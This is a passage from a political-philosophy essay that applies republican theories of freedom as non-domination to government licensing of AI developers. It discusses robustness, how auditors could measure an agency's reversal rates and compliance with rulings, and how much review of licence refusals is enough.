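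Carter and Shnayderman point out that defenders of non-interference also consider what might happen. They cite the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who compared a person's liberties to railway lines. Blocking a line reduces the driver's liberty even if he never meant to go that way. But Feinberg imagines the driver taking a different route, while republicans also imagine the people who control the points wanting something different.

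Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, describes a limit on which possibilities republicans consider, which Pettit calls "bounded probabilism". A power that someone already holds counts however unlikely they are to use it, but a power that nobody holds yet counts only if someone is likely enough to acquire it. A country with no AI licensing law is therefore not already under a licensing agency's power just because a future legislature might create one. But if Lutnick's June letter to Anthropic was lawful, the power behind it had existed for years, and the company had been subject to it while hardly anyone thought it applied to AI models.

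The philosopher Gerald Gaus thinks robustness leads to absurd results. He imagines a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept some nuclear missiles through the 1990s and maintained them as a hobby. Gaus had never heard of the general, who never did anything to him. Gaus accepts that he was a little less secure than he thought, but finds it strange to say that he was less free, or that he became freer when the general gave the missiles up. Paul Sagar makes a similar argument about OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries. It could sharply raise prices at any time, but it seems implausible that this possibility makes everyone in the world unfree.

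Lovett and Christopher McCammon try to exclude such cases by requiring a social relationship in which one person has to take the other into account. Bryan rejects this because a person can be dominated without knowing it, for example by someone who secretly manipulates their options. If the AI agency had a secret list of developers to refuse, the laboratory would be under the agency's power before it learned of the list.

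Bryan accepts that Gaus's general makes people less free but denies that this is absurd. Bryan thinks we should use robustness as a litmus test for institutions, not as a direct measure of anyone's freedom. The general's missiles are a sign of lax control of weapons, weak enforcement of the law and perhaps poor missile defences, all of which governments could improve. Bryan also counts only threats that come from intentional action, affect someone's standing as a citizen, and do not require a radically different world.

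For AI licensing, Bryan's litmus test would mean imagining a very bad director and seeing which safeguards fail. If such a director could keep a model offline for 45 days without a judge's approval, legislators have found a weakness they can repair without claiming that every developer already lives in fear.

Bryan admits that the most robust protections may conflict with popular control. If a constitution fixed the licence criteria so firmly that no hostile legislature could tighten them against small laboratories, voters who wanted stricter criteria after a serious accident couldn't have them either. Someone checking an AI law should therefore count very strong protection for applicants as a possible fault if it leaves everyone else unable to change the rules.

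### What an auditor could measure

An auditor would probably start with the reversal rate, the share of challenged decisions that a court or tribunal overturns. Suppose applicants challenge 30 refusals and the tribunal reverses three. Either the agency decides well or the tribunal is too reluctant to overturn its decisions. To find out, the auditor could ask independent experts to review all 30. If they think 12 were wrong, including the three reversals, then by their count the tribunal caught only a quarter of the mistakes.

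Delay is easier to measure, but averages can hide abuse. If the agency decides 99 applications in ten days each and takes 200 days over one from the director's loudest critic, the median is still ten days. The auditor should publish the longest delays and find out what caused them.

Compliance with adverse rulings is better evidence of control, because it shows officials doing something they didn't want to do. But a new agency will have few such rulings. If it loses five cases and obeys all five judgments, its true compliance rate could still be anywhere from excellent to fairly poor. An agency that obeyed only 55% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same record (0.55<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.05). Counting what officials do after a ruling, as the American and Australian studies of court cases did, would help to separate real compliance from a second refusal that is only better documented.

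International indices cover more cases but are less specific. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project, asks experts how often a country's government complies with important high-court decisions it disagrees with. It also asks how often the court's rulings merely reflect the government's wishes, regardless of what the judges sincerely think. Both questions concern cases in which the government wants to get its way, so they are close to what republicans care about. V-Dem combines the experts' answers and reports how uncertain the results are. Its 2026 edition covers years through 2025, so it can't reflect the June order or the *Slaughter* ruling on dismissals.

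The World Justice Project, which studies the rule of law, surveys legal practitioners and members of the public. Its 2025 index scores 143 countries and jurisdictions from 0 to 1 on measures such as whether courts effectively limit the government, whether officials face penalties for misconduct and whether administrative proceedings run without unreasonable delay.

Neither index measures a licensing office. A country can have excellent courts and forbid them to review its export controls, so a high national score could be misleading about AI licensing. The scores are more useful for judging how much a right of appeal protects a developer, because the same appeal clause gives much less protection in a country whose government ignores its judges.

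Even perfect figures for an agency wouldn't prove that anyone controls it. In the two-agency example, each agency has a 1% yearly chance of a wrongful refusal that stands, so if nothing changes, each has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.90). The two records would probably look the same, although one agency's record depends entirely on its kind head. The objection concerns anyone who could hold the power, but a clean record is evidence only about the officials who have held it. Applicants can also produce a clean record by censoring themselves, as Milton feared.

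Compliance is more informative when a check blocks something an official badly wants. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. Truman returned the mills the same day, and the strike went ahead. This is strong evidence that the courts controlled him on this matter, because complying meant giving up something he wanted. The June order was a similar test of American export controls, but officials lifted it before any court had ruled on it.

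Before any crisis, an auditor could send the agency the same test results under two company names, one belonging to a critic of the director, and compare the decisions. The agency could also run drills for emergency appeals. Matching decisions would show only how the present director behaves, but a drill in which no judge was available for nine days would reveal a weakness that doesn't depend on who the director is.

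### Who checks the checkers

The second agency's applicants rely on a court that reverses 95% of wrongful refusals, but something has to make the judges do this. If it is only their good character, the laboratory depends on the judges' kindness instead of the director's. As Moen explains, Kramer raises this objection against republicans because legal protection always depends on the wills of some officials. Pettit relies on citizens to resist officials who break the rules, but the habits that make citizens do this can change too. If every check needs another check outside it, the checks either go on forever or end with someone nobody checks.

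Republicans can answer that checks don't have to form a hierarchy. In a well-designed system, the director can refuse a licence but can't decide the appeal. A judge can reverse a refusal but can't stop a model that the director has approved. Legislators can rewrite the criteria but can't decide a pending case, and voters can remove the legislators. Each depends on others to carry out their decisions, so none can be the laboratory's master alone, even though none is perfectly reliable.

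Review by judges makes a difference even if judges are no better than directors. A kind director who answers to no one can close the laboratory after a change of heart, whereas a director subject to review can do so only if the judges also fail to protect it.

Adding checks helps only if they don't always fail together. Suppose a hostile director faces three checks, each with a 20% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. But if one president appoints the judges, can dismiss the auditor and can threaten the broadcasters who might report the abuse, that president could defeat all three. In the worst case, the checks always fail together and the chance remains 20%. An investigator should therefore pay less attention to the number of checks than to who appoints, pays and can dismiss the people running them.

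Some dependence remains even then, because no arrangement of offices would protect this laboratory if judges, legislators and voters all turned against small laboratories. Republicans have to accept that freedom rests partly on habits that many people share. They can still refuse to let it rest on the goodwill of one identifiable person, which is what the kindly master's slave relies on. The regress therefore suggests that control is always incomplete, but it doesn't show that control is impossible.

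### How much is enough

For Pettit, the safeguards are strong enough if people can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. He adds that what counts as a good reason depends on local standards, and that mere timidity doesn't count. Moen notes that Pettit knows this test is vague and compares the problem to deciding how securely a belief must be true before we call it knowledge.

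For the six employees, the test might be whether they could publish an article attacking the director and apply for a licence the next day. An auditor could ask developers anonymously whether they would dare to do this. If half of them said no, somebody would still have to decide whether their fear was reasonable. A 5% chance that a hostile director would succeed might not worry a company with ten products, but it could reasonably frighten a laboratory with only one.

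More control also has drawbacks. Suppose a tribunal could stop 99% of abusive refusals instead of 95% by rerunning every disputed test with its own experts. This would take another three weeks, keeping safe models off the market for longer. If the tribunal also reran the tests for disputed approvals, and let the models stay on sale meanwhile, patients would be exposed to the dangerous ones for three more weeks. Researchers can estimate all these effects, but the estimates don't determine how much delay or danger to accept to stop four more abusive refusals in every hundred attempts.

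Safeguards that are enough for one power may not be enough for another. A two-week block on one feature of a large company's model probably calls for weaker safeguards than a permanent ban on a laboratory's only product, and an order cutting off a service that thousands of clinics use calls for stronger ones than either. Officials shouldn't set these standards themselves, because they would be deciding how closely others may check them. On Pettit's later account, citizens must also share control of that decision, so legislators should set the standards in public after hearing from developers and people at risk. The auditor can tell legislators that five of every hundred abusive refusals would survive review, but if they accept that figure, they should have to explain it to the people who might receive such a refusal.
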